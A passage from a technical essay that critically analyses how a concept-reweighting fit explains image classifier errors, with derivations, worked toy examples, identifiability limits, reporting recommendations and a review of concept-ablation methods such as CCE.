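6. Subtract the step size times the gradient from each weight, then return to step 3.
7. Save the weights, the remaining KL divergence, the number of steps and every setting.

Neither network has to run again after step 1, so even thousands of fits take little compute. The loss never rises if the step size is at most 2K²/(T²S), where S is the largest sum of squared similarities for any class and picture. For K = 50 attributes, similarities near 0.25 and a scale factor of T = 100, this limit is about 0.16.

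### What one picture can determine

The following derivation does not come from Subramanyam and colleagues or any other source, but it needs only the gradient above. During the fit for one picture, the similarities stay constant and only q changes. Adding up all the steps from a starting weight of 1 gives

$$w_k^c=1-a_c\,\omega_k^c, \qquad a_c=\frac{\eta T}{K}\sum_t\big(q_c^{(t)}-p_c\big)$$

where η is the step size and *t* counts the steps. The reference model affects the result only through a_c, which is one number per class. These numbers sum to zero because both distributions sum to 1, so with two classes the reference model determines a single number.

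Within each class, the weight changes are therefore proportional to the similarities that the attribute model assigned before the fit began. If the fit has to lower the probability of the cat class, it reduces the weight of the phrase that best matches the picture the most. Two task classifiers that both give this cat 0.80 for "dog" lead to the same fitted weights, even if one ignores whiskers and the other reacts to a lawn in the background. If the second classifier gave "dog" 0.95 instead, the weight changes would be larger, but their ranking by size would stay the same.

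For two classes, the result of the fit has a closed form. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sums of squared similarities for the two classes, and let D be the change in log-odds that the fit has to produce, ln(p₁/p₂) − ln(q₁/q₂), with q taken before the fit. Then

$$w_k^1=1+\frac{K}{T}\,\frac{D}{S_1+S_2}\,\omega_k^1, \qquad w_k^2=1-\frac{K}{T}\,\frac{D}{S_1+S_2}\,\omega_k^2$$

As an example, suppose each class has 50 attributes with similarities near 0.25, the scale factor is 100, and the required change is −3.6, about the change required for the cat photograph. An attribute of class 1 with a similarity of 0.30 ends at a weight of 0.914, and one with a similarity of 0.20 ends at 0.942. A small, nearly uniform reduction in the weights is enough to reverse the prediction, and the differences between the weights reflect the attribute model's scores.

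Changing the loss doesn't avoid this limit, because any loss that depends only on the class probabilities has a gradient of the same form, a number for the class multiplied by ω. Momentum doesn't avoid it either, since a running sum of multiples of ω is still a multiple of ω.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, gives an even less informative result. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. With one picture, ω appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Within a class, the weights of all attributes with positive similarity then change by the same amount, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator, so the fit produces no ranking. AdamW, which Subramanyam and colleagues used to train PIM, also shrinks every weight by the same factor at each step, which leaves equal weights equal.

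Constraints on the weights change the pattern without adding information about the task classifier. If the weights can't go below zero, those on the attributes with the highest similarities reach zero first. If each class's weights must keep a constant sum, lowering a class's score shifts weight from its best-matching attributes to its worst-matching ones.

An intercept is a free number added to each class's logit. For a single picture, the intercepts alone can reproduce the reference model's probabilities exactly, with every attribute weight left at 1. That picture's output therefore gives no reason to prefer an explanation by attributes over a general bias towards dogs.

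### What a batch adds

If N pictures share one set of weights, each weight's gradient averages over the pictures. Writing r for the gap q − p, the average splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\omega_{nk}^c\,r_{nc}=\bar{\omega}_k^c\,\bar{r}_c+\mathrm{cov}(\omega_k^c,\,r_c)$$

The product of the averages again ranks attributes by how well they match the pictures. The covariance is positive if the attribute model's probability for "cat" exceeds the task classifier's by the most in pictures where "thin whiskers" scores high, so a ranking based on the covariance also depends on what the task classifier did.

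In a batch that contains only cats labelled "dog", the product is at first much larger than the covariance. Suppose the gap averages 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each attribute's similarity has a standard deviation of 0.02 across pictures. The covariance is then at most 0.002, while the product is 0.21 for an attribute with an average similarity of 0.30 and 0.14 for one with an average of 0.20. On the first step, the covariance can therefore reorder two attributes only if their average similarities are within about 0.006 of each other.

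Further steps shrink the average gap, after which the covariance drives the updates, but very slowly. With 50 attributes averaging 0.25 and varying independently, gradient descent closes the shared part of the gap roughly 7,800 times as fast as the parts that separate individual attributes. If fitting stops once the average KL divergence looks small, the ranking can still come mostly from the attribute model. The lack of a stopping rule in the published description is therefore a serious omission.

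Including pictures that the task classifier gets right, along with an intercept for each class, helps the fit. The fit can then subtract each attribute's average similarity before applying the change in its weight, because the intercept absorbs what the subtraction removes. The weights have to account only for the covariance, and the problem stays convex. The intercepts can also represent a general bias towards dogs, so the fit doesn't have to attribute that bias to underweighting whiskers.

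### Maximum aggregation

For their explanations, Subramanyam and colleagues used the maximum version, whose logit is

$$z_c(w)=T\max_k\, w_k^c\,\omega_k^c$$

Only the attribute with the highest weighted similarity affects a class's logit, so its weight gets the gradient Tω(q_c − p_c) and the weights of the other attributes in that class get zero. Adam leaves those other weights unchanged, because its running averages for them stay at zero.

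In a class that must lose probability, the top attribute loses weight until its weighted similarity drops to that of the runner-up. The two then fall together until they reach the next attribute, and so on. Every attribute whose original similarity ω was above some level *m* ends with a weight of about m/ω, and the rest keep a weight of 1. With a scale factor of 100, lowering the logit by 1.8 reduces the weight of every attribute within 0.018 of the top similarity. In a class that must gain probability, the top attribute gains weight and no other weight changes.

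For a single picture, the reduced attributes are therefore the phrases that the attribute model matched most strongly to it. The hair-colour example from CelebA fits this account if "Browning Tresses" and "Red Highlights" were the two strongest matches. "Thin Whiskers" would also lose weight in any cat photograph where it was the strongest match and the task classifier gave "cat" a lower probability than PIM did.

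Taking the maximum also makes the problem non-convex. Suppose two attributes of a class have the same similarity and the class's probability has to increase. Raising either attribute's weight by the right amount δ gives a perfect fit. The midpoint between these two solutions raises both weights by δ/2, which raises the maximum only half as far and leaves a positive KL divergence. In a convex problem, the midpoint would also fit perfectly. In practice, if one phrase scores 0.261 and another 0.260, a difference of 0.001 determines which one appears in the explanation.

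In a batch, different pictures can have different leading attributes, so more weights change. But an attribute that never leads keeps its starting weight of 1, so a weight of 1 may just mean that the fit never tested the attribute.

### Equations and unknowns

One picture supplies C − 1 independent probabilities for C classes, since they sum to 1. The fit has a weight for each of the K attributes of each class, or KC unknowns. An exact count for the phrase lists that Subramanyam and colleagues requested shows how many pictures would be needed for there to be as many equations as weights:

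| Dataset | Weights | Equations per picture | Fewest pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Cats vs Dogs | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Waterbirds | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| PACS | 210 | 6 | 35 |
| CIFAR100 | 5,000 | 99 | 51 |
| DomainNet | 34,500 | 344 | 101 |
| ImageNet | 100,000 | 999 | 101 |

One picture from Cats vs Dogs leaves 99 of the 100 dimensions unconstrained. Gradient descent finds the exact solution closest to the starting weights, but other solutions fit the data equally well.

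Having enough pictures is necessary to identify the weights, but not sufficient. Under mean aggregation, the weights are identifiable when every change in them alters the difference between two class logits in at least one picture. The loss then has exactly one minimum, provided the task classifier gives every class a probability above zero. For two classes, the weights are identifiable if, in a table of similarities with one row per picture and one column per attribute, and with the signs reversed for the second class, no column is a linear combination of the others.

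The embedding space also limits how many attributes can have identifiable weights. The text and image embeddings of ViT-B-32, the CLIP model used in DECIDER, have 512 dimensions, and each similarity is a linear function of the picture's normalised embedding. With two classes, the weights therefore cannot all be identified if there are more than 512 attributes in total, however large the batch. The practical limit is probably much lower, because PIM's training moves pictures of the same class towards a common direction, which makes their similarities rise and fall together.

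Correlated attributes make the weights unstable well before they stop being identifiable. If "thin whiskers" and "long whiskers" have almost the same similarities in every picture, raising one weight and lowering the other hardly changes the output. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.99 between two predictors multiplies the variance of their estimated coefficients by about 50, and the weights here lose precision in a similar way. Small changes in the batch can then change which whisker phrase appears neglected.

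The same problem arises between classes. If all similarities stay near 0.25 and the scale factor is 100, lowering every cat weight by 4 percent reduces the cat logit by 1, and raising every dog weight by 4 percent increases the dog logit by 1. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so the two changes have the same effect. The fit can therefore hardly distinguish too little weight on cat attributes from too much weight on dog attributes.

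The wording of the text inputs may add to the correlation. The diagram by Subramanyam and colleagues shows each phrase in a template such as "A photo of a cat with", so every cat attribute's embedding also contains the class name. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that descriptors written by language models lose most of their accuracy in CLIP classification when the class name is removed. That result is for CLIP, not PIM, but it suggests that similarity to "a cat with thin whiskers" may mostly measure similarity to "cat". Training PIM on the phrases without the class name would remove this source of overlap.

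The same work obtains attribute weights in two ways that resemble the two parts of the batch gradient. One uses each attribute's average similarity to the pictures in a class, and the other trains a linear probe (a linear classifier) on the similarities. Training the probe to match the task classifier's probabilities instead of the labels would make it a batch fit like the one above, except that all classes would share one pool of attributes.

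### Remedies and their costs

With five concept groups per class, Cats vs Dogs has 10 weights instead of 100. The gradient for a group's weight is the sum of its members' gradients, so the weight for a group of 20 fur phrases changes about ten times as much as the weight for a group of two whisker phrases with the same average similarity. Dividing each group's step by its number of phrases corrects this for plain gradient descent. But a grouped fit can't separate properties within a group, so a poor grouping hides real differences.

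Requiring the weights to be non-negative makes the explanation easier to understand, because no attribute can count against its own class. The constraint also keeps the problem convex under mean aggregation. With a scale factor of 100, it often has no effect, as in the two-class example, where the weights stayed above 0.9. With no scale factor, producing the same probabilities would require changes in the logits 100 times as large relative to the similarities, and the constraint could rule out any fit that relies only on lowering weights.

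An L2 penalty adds λ times the sum of squared changes from 1 to the loss. Under mean aggregation this gives a single minimum for any number of pictures. For one picture, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w_k^c=1-\frac{T}{2\lambda K}\,(q_c-p_c)\,\omega_k^c$$

This has the same form as the result of gradient descent. The penalty selects one answer, but the attribute model still determines the ranking. The penalty is more useful in a batch, where it keeps the weights of correlated attributes close together. It also makes the match to the task classifier less exact, by an amount that depends on λ.

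An L1 penalty uses the absolute changes instead and favours explanations with few attributes. For one picture and two classes, a very small L1 penalty puts the whole change on the attribute with the largest absolute similarity on either list. In the example with 50 attributes per class, the weight of an attribute with a similarity of 0.30 would go from 1 to −5, because a single attribute has little influence on the mean. If weights can only fall and must stay between 0 and 1, at least six such attributes have to go to zero. In a batch, the penalty tends to keep one of several correlated attributes in the explanation and drop the others, and changing a few pictures can change which one it keeps.

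An on/off search fits the aim of Subramanyam and colleagues better than continuous weights do, since they describe looking for an "optimal subset of attributes". Ten groups have 1,024 subsets and 20 have about a million, all of which a computer can score from the stored similarities. One hundred separate phrases have about 10³⁰ subsets, far too many to score. The search works with either aggregation and doesn't need convexity. Its main advantage is that a researcher can list every subset that matches the task classifier within a tolerance. If removing "whiskers" works as well as removing "ears and fur", both appear on the list. Its drawback is that the results depend on the choice of groups and on whether the mean divides by the original or the remaining number of attributes.

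Shapley averaging removes the groups one at a time in every possible order and scores each group by the average change in KL divergence when it is removed. Groups with interchangeable effects get equal scores. Averaging the class logit instead would add nothing under mean aggregation with a constant divisor, because each attribute's average is then its own term, (T/K)ω. The calculation needs either the same 2^G subset scores as a full search over G groups or a random sample of orders. The groups' scores add up to the change in KL divergence from removing all of them. With all groups removed, the model gives every class the same probability, so this total doesn't measure how well any subset matches the task classifier.

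Restarting the fit from several different weights can show that the data don't determine the weights, but it doesn't fix the problem. Under mean aggregation, restarts that reach the same KL divergence with different weights reveal the flat valley, and the spread of each weight shows how little the data constrain it. Under maximum aggregation, restarts can also end in separate minima that emphasize different attributes. Averaging the runs would hide these differences, so the spread should appear next to each reported weight. Always starting from uniform weights would give the same answer each time and make a poorly determined result look stable.

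For a two-class task, a practical design uses five to ten groups per class, mean aggregation, an intercept, a light L2 penalty and a few hundred pictures that include correct predictions. Repeating the fit on resampled batches shows which weight changes persist. This design can explain a pattern across many pictures, but not a single picture. For one picture, the complete list of matching subsets is more informative than any single set of weights.

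## Reading the fitted weights

Subramanyam and colleagues give example explanations for pictures from Waterbirds, CelebA and Cats vs Dogs, and discuss two in the text. In the CelebA picture, the task classifier gets the person's hair colour wrong and PIM gets it right. To match the task classifier's probabilities, the fit reduced the influence of "Browning Tresses" and "Red Highlights", which the researchers take as evidence that the classifier may not have considered those attributes. They attribute the other error, the cat labelled as a dog, to too little focus on attributes such as "Thin Whiskers".

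On their project page, Subramanyam and colleagues write that the classifier "may have overlooked" the hair attributes but that it "failed to focus" on the whiskers. The same procedure produced both results, and they report nothing that would justify the more confident wording about the whiskers. They also report no quantitative test of the explanations, since all their tables are about error detection.

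The reduced attributes should be expected to belong to the correct class. In a two-class task, if PIM is right and the task classifier is wrong, PIM gives the correct class more probability than the task classifier does, so the fit has to lower weights on that class's list. Some sensible-looking cat attribute would therefore lose weight whatever caused the error.

### From a lower weight to neglect

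To get from "the fit lowered the weight of whiskers" to "the task classifier neglected whiskers", one needs at least five premises:

1. PIM's score for "thin whiskers" measures whiskers, which Subramanyam and colleagues did not check.
2. PIM gives whiskers roughly the right weight. If PIM relies on them too much, a lower weight may be an improvement.
3. No very different set of weights fits equally well. For a single picture this is false, as the derivations for the fit showed.
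4. The list includes whatever caused the error, even if that was the background.
5. Two models that output the same probabilities also weigh the attributes alike. The example of the sofa and the lawn contradicts this as a general rule.

Saying that neglect *caused* the error also implies that the classifier would have answered "cat" if it had used the whiskers properly. Only an experiment on the task classifier itself can support that claim.

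Subramanyam and colleagues also expect the converged weights to highlight the attributes that significantly affect the task classifier's predictions. On this reading, a high weight suggests that the classifier uses the attribute. But under maximum aggregation most weights keep their starting value, so nearly every attribute would count as influential.

### One picture worked through

An invented case makes the problem concrete. Suppose the attribute model scores a cat photograph on three concept groups: ears, muzzle and coat. Each group pairs a cat phrase with a dog phrase for the same body part, such as "short muzzle" and "long muzzle", and one weight applies to both. A group's margin is its contribution to the cat logit minus its contribution to the dog logit. The margins are 0.6 for ears, 1.5 for muzzle and 0.3 for coat, so the attribute model's output is

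$$P(\text{cat})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=0.6\,w_{ears}+1.5\,w_{muzzle}+0.3\,w_{coat}$$

With all weights at 1, the attribute model has z = 2.4 and a cat probability of 0.917. The task classifier, which is the reference model, gives a cat probability of 0.30. The KL divergence from the task classifier to the attribute model is 1.16 nats. The two models would match exactly at z = ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847.

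| Weights (ears, muzzle, coat) | Cat probability | Remaining KL, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.917 | 1.16 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.858 | 0.80 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.711 | 0.36 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.891 | 0.97 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.500 | 0.08 |
| 0.28, −0.80, 0.64 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 1, −1.16, 1 | 0.300 | 0 |
| −4.41, 1, 1 | 0.300 | 0 |
| −0.35, −0.35, −0.35 | 0.300 | 0 |

Removing the muzzle has the largest effect of any single removal, but the attribute model still outputs "cat" with a probability of 0.711. Gradient descent from equal weights ends at 0.28, −0.80 and 0.64, which matches the task classifier exactly. The muzzle's weight changed most only because its margin was the largest, but someone who saw only this result would probably report that the classifier had neglected the muzzle.

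The last three rows of the table match the task classifier just as well. One changes only the muzzle's weight, one changes only the ears' weight, and the last gives all three groups the same weight, so it singles out none of them. All four fits are exact, so the task classifier's output for this picture can't be used to choose among them.

A weight of −0.80 means that the more the muzzle resembles a cat's, the more it counts towards "dog". If the classifier simply ignored the muzzle, the fitted weight would be zero. This reversal would be a strange thing for a classifier to learn, and a reader who sees only that the weight "fell" could easily miss it.

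### When neglect cannot explain the error

Neglecting an attribute can weaken or remove its influence but not reverse it, so weights that represent neglect should stay between 0 and 1. In this picture all three margins favour "cat", so with non-negative weights z cannot fall below zero and the cat probability cannot fall below 0.5. The best fit within these limits sets all three weights to zero and leaves a mismatch of 0.08 nats with the reference model's output.

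Even if the classifier ignored the ears, muzzle and coat, that therefore can't explain the error by itself. Something else must have moved it towards "dog", most likely a factor outside the list, such as the background or a general bias from class imbalance. The classifier could also have misread a listed attribute, for instance by treating this muzzle as long. The other influence has to contribute −0.85 to z if the classifier ignored all three groups, and −3.25 if it used them as the attribute model does.

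The constrained fit reduced the divergence from 1.16 to 0.08 nats, or by 93 percent, but it did not reproduce the error. It gives "dog" a probability of 0.50, while the task classifier gives it 0.70. A report should therefore state the fitted probabilities as well as the divergence.

This diagnosis depends on the paired weights. Suppose instead that each class has its own weights, as in the diagram by Subramanyam and colleagues, and that the ear phrases contribute 8.4 to the cat logit and 7.8 to the dog logit. Lowering only the weight of the cat's ear phrase, to 0.61, now gives exactly 0.30. No weight is negative, so the result looks like partial neglect of ears.

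But those contributions come from cosines of 0.252 and 0.234, with a scale factor of 100 and three groups, and cosines like these change little from picture to picture. The reduced weight subtracts 3.25 from this picture's cat logit and would still subtract 2.99 if the cat phrase's cosine were 0.232, so it acts almost like a fixed bias towards dogs. Reducing "Thin Whiskers" may also act almost like a fixed bias, because DECIDER's similarities also enter each class's score separately.

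### What a remaining divergence indicates

A high remaining KL divergence across many pictures suggests that the list lacks a concept the task classifier uses. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this idea by defining a set of concepts as complete if their scores contain everything needed to recover the model's prediction. According to *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), if the scores are not sufficient, the model probably bases its prediction on information that the concepts don't capture.

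A list with most of the relevant attributes may not explain most of the errors, because a single missing concept can matter a great deal. In an extreme case described by Yeh and colleagues, a model has *m* independent yes-or-no concepts, each present half the time, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are present and 0 otherwise. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can predict the output no better than chance.

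Their completeness score is the ratio of two accuracies, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from each. The numerator uses the best accuracy possible when only the concept scores are passed through the rest of the model, and the denominator uses the model's own accuracy. If a two-class model is right 75 percent of the time and the concept scores allow 65 percent, the score is (0.65 − 0.50)/(0.75 − 0.50) = 0.6.

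Both accuracies in this score are measured against the true labels, so concepts that reproduce the task classifier's correct answers but none of its mistakes can still score well. For explaining errors, a better measure is the KL divergence to the classifier's own probabilities, computed separately for the pictures it gets wrong.

A poor match can also come from how the attribute model combines its scores. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define the model completeness error as the smallest mismatch that any suitable function of the concept representations can achieve. A weighted sum is only one such function, so its mismatch may be larger. In the odd-or-even example, the full set of concepts determines the output, but applying a softmax to a weighted sum of them cannot reproduce it.

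One can separate the two causes by training a small neural network to predict the task classifier's probabilities from the attribute scores and measuring the KL divergence on pictures it has not seen. If the network does much better than the weighted sum, the scores contain the needed information, but the weighted sum is too simple to use it. If neither matches well, missing concepts are the more likely cause, although too few training pictures could have the same effect.

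A low divergence is weaker evidence. In the table for the single cat photograph, four fits reach zero divergence whether or not a background caused the error. Even across many pictures, a score named "short muzzle" may rise and fall with the background, so the list could be complete and still have wrong names. Yeh and colleagues raise a similar concern about concepts that have a very high completeness score but are not coherent to people.

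### Three pictures that determine the weights

Several pictures can determine the weights if the balance of attributes differs between them. Here are three cats, again with invented margins, and a different task classifier:

| Picture | Ears | Muzzle | Coat | Attribute model's logit difference | Task classifier's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
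| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Weights of 1 for ears, 0 for muzzle and 1 for coat reproduce all three task classifier values: 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6 and 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2. No other weights do, because the three rows give three independent equations in three unknowns. If the task classifier combines these margins in a weighted sum, the muzzle margin has no effect on its output.

Fitting each picture separately would have hidden this. Gradient descent from equal weights gives ears, muzzle and coat weights of (0.67, 0.17, 0.83) for A, (0.68, 0.86, 0.89) for B and (0.90, 0.56, 0.51) for C. In each picture, the largest reduction falls on the group with the largest margin, which is the muzzle in A, the ears in B and the coat in C.

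The task classifier labels all three cats correctly, with probabilities of 0.71, 0.83 and 0.77. Ignoring the muzzle only makes it less confident, so collecting only misclassified images can miss useful evidence of neglected concepts.

The solution is unique only if the task classifier has no general bias. With a constant −1 added to every logit difference, weights of 1.49, 0.35 and 1.58 fit the three pictures equally well. A fourth picture can distinguish the two explanations. If its margins were all 1, the weights without the constant would predict a logit difference of 2.0, and those with it would predict 2.43. With many more pictures than unknowns, some can be held out to check the fit's predictions.

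A weight may not measure an attribute's importance, even when it is unique. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with two variables, in which the first is the signal plus a disturbance and the second is the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the correct weights are 1 and −1. The second variable's weight is therefore as large as the first's, although the second variable contains no signal.

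An attribute score can get a negative weight because it cancels something unwanted in another score. Suppose the ears score reflects both ear shape and the sharpness of the picture, while the coat score reflects only the sharpness. For a task classifier that responds to ear shape alone, the fit would give ears a weight of 1 and coat a weight of −1. The negative weight only cancels the sharpness in the ears score, but a reader might take it to mean that the classifier treats a cat-like coat as evidence for "dog". Interpreting the signs therefore requires first checking what each score responds to and how the scores correlate.

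### Rules for reporting a fit

A report on a fit should first give the KL divergence before and after fitting, the fitted probabilities next to the task classifier's, and the number of pictures whose label the fitted model reproduces. It should also state any limits on the weights, because they affect how the fit can be interpreted. For the cat photograph above, the remaining divergence is zero without limits and 0.08 nats with non-negative weights. Only the non-negative fit shows that neglecting concepts doesn't fully explain the classifier's output.

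The report should give each weight as a range across the models that fit nearly as well as the best one, which statisticians call a Rashomon set. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) reviews several methods for measuring a variable's importance across such a set and concludes that a range describes it better than a single value. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) has a format that would be easy to reuse. It removes each variable's contribution from every saved model and plots the lowest, highest and average increase in the loss, with a separate marker for the best model.

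If we add a free term for everything outside the list and keep the three weights between 0 and 1, each weight can take any value in that range and the fit to the single cat photograph can still be exact. The photograph therefore provides no evidence about which group the classifier neglected. But the extra term always lies between −3.25 and −0.85, so the finding to report is that every exact fit of this kind includes some push towards "dog" from outside the three groups.

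The three-picture case gives much narrower ranges. If each fitted logit difference may miss its target by up to 0.1, which adds about 0.001 nats per picture to the loss, the weight lies between 0.86 and 1.14 for ears, between −0.14 and 0.14 for muzzle, and between 0.79 and 1.21 for coat. These ranges still hold only if there is no general bias and the list of concepts is complete. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) treats unobserved variables and equally good models together as a problem for variable importance, and both are present here.

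When the list is long, a single number for agreement between fits is also useful. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) proposes one for sets of near-optimal models. It is based on the feature that most often ranks among the top few in importance, and it gives the share of models in which that feature falls outside the top few. A value of 0.6 means that even this feature ranks among the top few in only 40 percent of the models. If "thin whiskers" had the largest reduction in only 40 percent of equally good fits, presenting it as the explanation would be misleading.

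The wording of an explanation should claim no more than the fit supports. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examined 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and found that readers could take roughly half as stronger than the evidence. Verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" are part of the problem because they can imply a cause that the experiment did not establish. "Overlooked" and "failed to focus" can do the same in DECIDER's explanations.

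In *Position*, a paper on causal claims about the inner workings of models, Lin and Liu (2026) ask researchers to state whether a claim is causal, how the evidence identifies the cause and which assumptions it needs. They also ask them to stress-test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. For a reweighting fit, a natural assumption to test is that the list of concepts is complete. A researcher can add a background group, repeat the fit and report whether the reduced weight on whiskers remains.

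For DECIDER's cat, a researcher could write that reducing the weight of "thin whiskers" is one way to make PIM reproduce the classifier's output for that picture. If the reduction persisted across many pictures, resampled batches and an added background group, the researcher could write that the classifier's outputs are consistent with too little weight on whiskers. To claim that the classifier ignored the whiskers, the researcher would still need an experiment on the classifier itself.

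## Ablating concepts inside the task classifier

The weight fit uses only output probabilities, so it can't distinguish two task classifiers that both give the cat photograph 0.80 for "dog" but for different reasons. Their internal features may differ, and a researcher with access to those features can alter them and see how each classifier's own output changes.

Most image classifiers have an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of features *h*, and a head, which turns the features into class scores. In a ResNet18, the list has 512 numbers and the head is usually a single linear layer. Suppose instead that there are only two features, one for whiskers and one for a sofa, and that both are −1 for a picture of a cat with faint whiskers on a lawn. The cat logit minus the dog logit is 1.39 times the sofa feature in classifier A and 1.39 times the whisker feature in classifier B, so both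 give "cat" a probability of 0.20. Raising the whisker feature to 1 raises B's probability to 0.80 and leaves A's unchanged.

A single feature in a real network is unlikely to represent whiskers, so a researcher has to use either example pictures or text to find a direction in feature space that does.

### From text to the classifier's features

A classifier trained only on pictures and class labels can't embed the phrase "thin whiskers". CLIP can, so one solution is to translate the classifier's features into CLIP's space. Moayeri and colleagues reported in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) that a linear map can connect the two. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, learn an affine map by least squares. They run the same pictures through both encoders and choose the matrix W and offset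 d that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|W h_n + d - e_n\|^2$$

where h_n holds the classifier's features for picture *n* and e_n is CLIP's embedding of it. The pictures need no labels. For a phrase with text embedding *t*,

$$t\cdot(Wh+d)=(W^{\top}t)\cdot h+t\cdot d$$

so the map gives every phrase its own direction, Wᵀt, among the classifier's features.

Any error in the map carries over to the concept scores. If CLIP's embeddings have length 1 and the map misses them by 0.3 on average, it captures about 91 percent of their squared length. An error of that size in a random direction in 512 dimensions still typically shifts a phrase's score by about 0.3/√512, or 0.013. If a phrase's similarity varies by only 0.02 from picture to picture, as in the earlier batch example, the error is more than half of that variation.

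A map can also fit well for the wrong reason, as the explanation model did in the example of the sofa and the lawn. If that classifier's features record only the background, and every cat in the map's training pictures sits on a sofa with its whiskers showing, the least-squares map will predict CLIP's whisker content from the sofa, and the classifier will appear to represent whiskers when it doesn't.

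### Features or head

Hu and colleagues use the map to determine whether a classifier's error comes from its encoder or its head. They studied a ResNet18 trained on RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet pictures in ten classes such as truck, ship and deer. They take a picture that the classifier gets wrong and CLIP gets right, translate the classifier's features into CLIP's space, and classify the result by its similarity to the class names. If this gives the wrong label, they attribute the error to the encoder. If it gives the right label, the features held enough information, so they attribute the error to the head. About 40 percent of ordinary misclassifications were encoder errors and 60 percent were head errors. For pictures with small, deliberately misleading changes, 90 percent were encoder errors.

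This distinction matters for a claim that the classifier neglects a concept. Retraining the head might help if the features contain information about the whiskers and the head gives it too little weight, but it can't help if the encoder never encoded that information.

Hu and colleagues state that the diagnosis assumes a high-quality map, since a poor one can garble good features and make the encoder seem at fault. Another difficulty is that classifying the translated features by similarity to class names amounts to applying a second linear head to the features the trained head uses, because the translation is affine and the length of a picture's feature vector doesn't affect which class wins. A "head error" is therefore a picture that the second head gets right and the trained head gets wrong. Any two imperfect heads will produce some of these. Counting the pictures that only the trained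 head gets right would show whether it is the weaker of the two.

To find the concepts involved, they check whether one concept scores higher than another, such as "metallic" over "ears" in a picture of a truck. RIVAL10 has 18 annotated attributes, which gives 324 ordered pairs. For each pair, they take the share of misclassified trucks in which the first concept scores higher, subtract the same share for correctly classified trucks, and look for large absolute differences. This shows how the classifier's features differ between its errors and its successes, but not whether changing a feature would change the output.

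### Adding concepts until the classifier is right

*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) presents CCE, a method that takes a misclassified picture and looks for a small mixture of concepts that would correct the label if added to the picture's features. In one example, a classifier labels a zebra as an African hunting dog. A large positive score for "stripes" means that adding stripes makes "zebra" more likely, and a negative score for "polka dots" means that removing polka dots does too.

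The concept directions come from example pictures, without CLIP. For each of 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur, Abid and colleagues collected 100 pictures that show the concept and 100 that don't. They ran the pictures through the classifier's encoder and, for each concept, trained a support vector machine on the outputs. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible gap. The direction c_i for concept *i* is perpendicular to the boundary between the groups. They dropped two concepts whose support vector machines were less than 70 percent accurate on held-out pictures, which left 168.

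A picture's signed distance from the boundary, m_i = c_i·h + φ_i, measures how much of the concept it shows, where φ_i is the boundary's offset. Let M_i be the largest such distance in the pictures used to learn the concept. CCE then minimises

$$-\ln P\Big(y\,\Big|\,h+\sum_i w_i M_i c_i\Big)+0.1\,\|w\|_1+0.01\,\|w\|_2$$

where *y* is the correct class and P is the probability that the unchanged head gives it. The penalties favour explanations with few concepts. Scaling by M_i means that a weight of 1 adds as much of a concept as the most extreme example shows.

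Two rules keep the changes realistic. CCE may not add a concept that the picture already shows (m_i > 0) or remove one that it lacks. It also may not push a concept beyond the range in the examples, so for additions

$$w_i\le\frac{M_i-m_i}{M_i}$$

If the most striped example has a distance of 2 and the zebra has −0.5, the weight for stripes can't exceed 1.25. After each gradient descent step, the algorithm resets any weight outside its limits to the nearest allowed value. The published formula for the lower limit divides by the smallest distance, but the scaling requires dividing by M_i. Because the smallest distance is normally negative, the published formula would force a concept to be added when the limit is meant to allow its removal. Anyone rebuilding CCE should correct this.

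The limits apply to each concept separately. Because the concepts' directions overlap, adding "snow" and "ice" together can raise the snow score well beyond any in the examples, even though each weight is within its limit.

For a linear head, the gradient of the first term shows why this method can separate classifiers that the weight fit can't. Let V_j be the head's weights for class *j* and q_j its current probability. Then the derivative with respect to w_i is

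$$-M_i\,c_i\cdot\Big(V_y-\sum_j q_j V_j\Big)$$

The more closely a concept's direction aligns with what this head uses to recognise the correct class, the more weight the concept gains. In the weight fit, the corresponding factor was a similarity from the attribute model, but here it comes from the task classifier. For the toy classifiers A and B, CCE would correct one by adding "sofa" and the other by adding "whiskers".

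### Planted correlations

Abid and colleagues tested CCE on errors whose likely cause they knew. They trained 20 classifiers to recognise cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants, each on 750 pictures in which one class always appeared with the same extra concept. For example, every dog might be in snow. They then took 50 misclassified pictures of that class without the concept and checked whether CCE ranked the missing concept among the top three.

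| Method | Concept in top three | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.02 | 82.65 |
| Directional derivative | 0.003 | 76.5 |
| CoCoX | 0.73 | 4.63 |
| CCE, one concept at a time | 0.91 | 2.00 |
| CCE | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| CCE on a classifier without the planted correlation | 0.04 | 32.3 |

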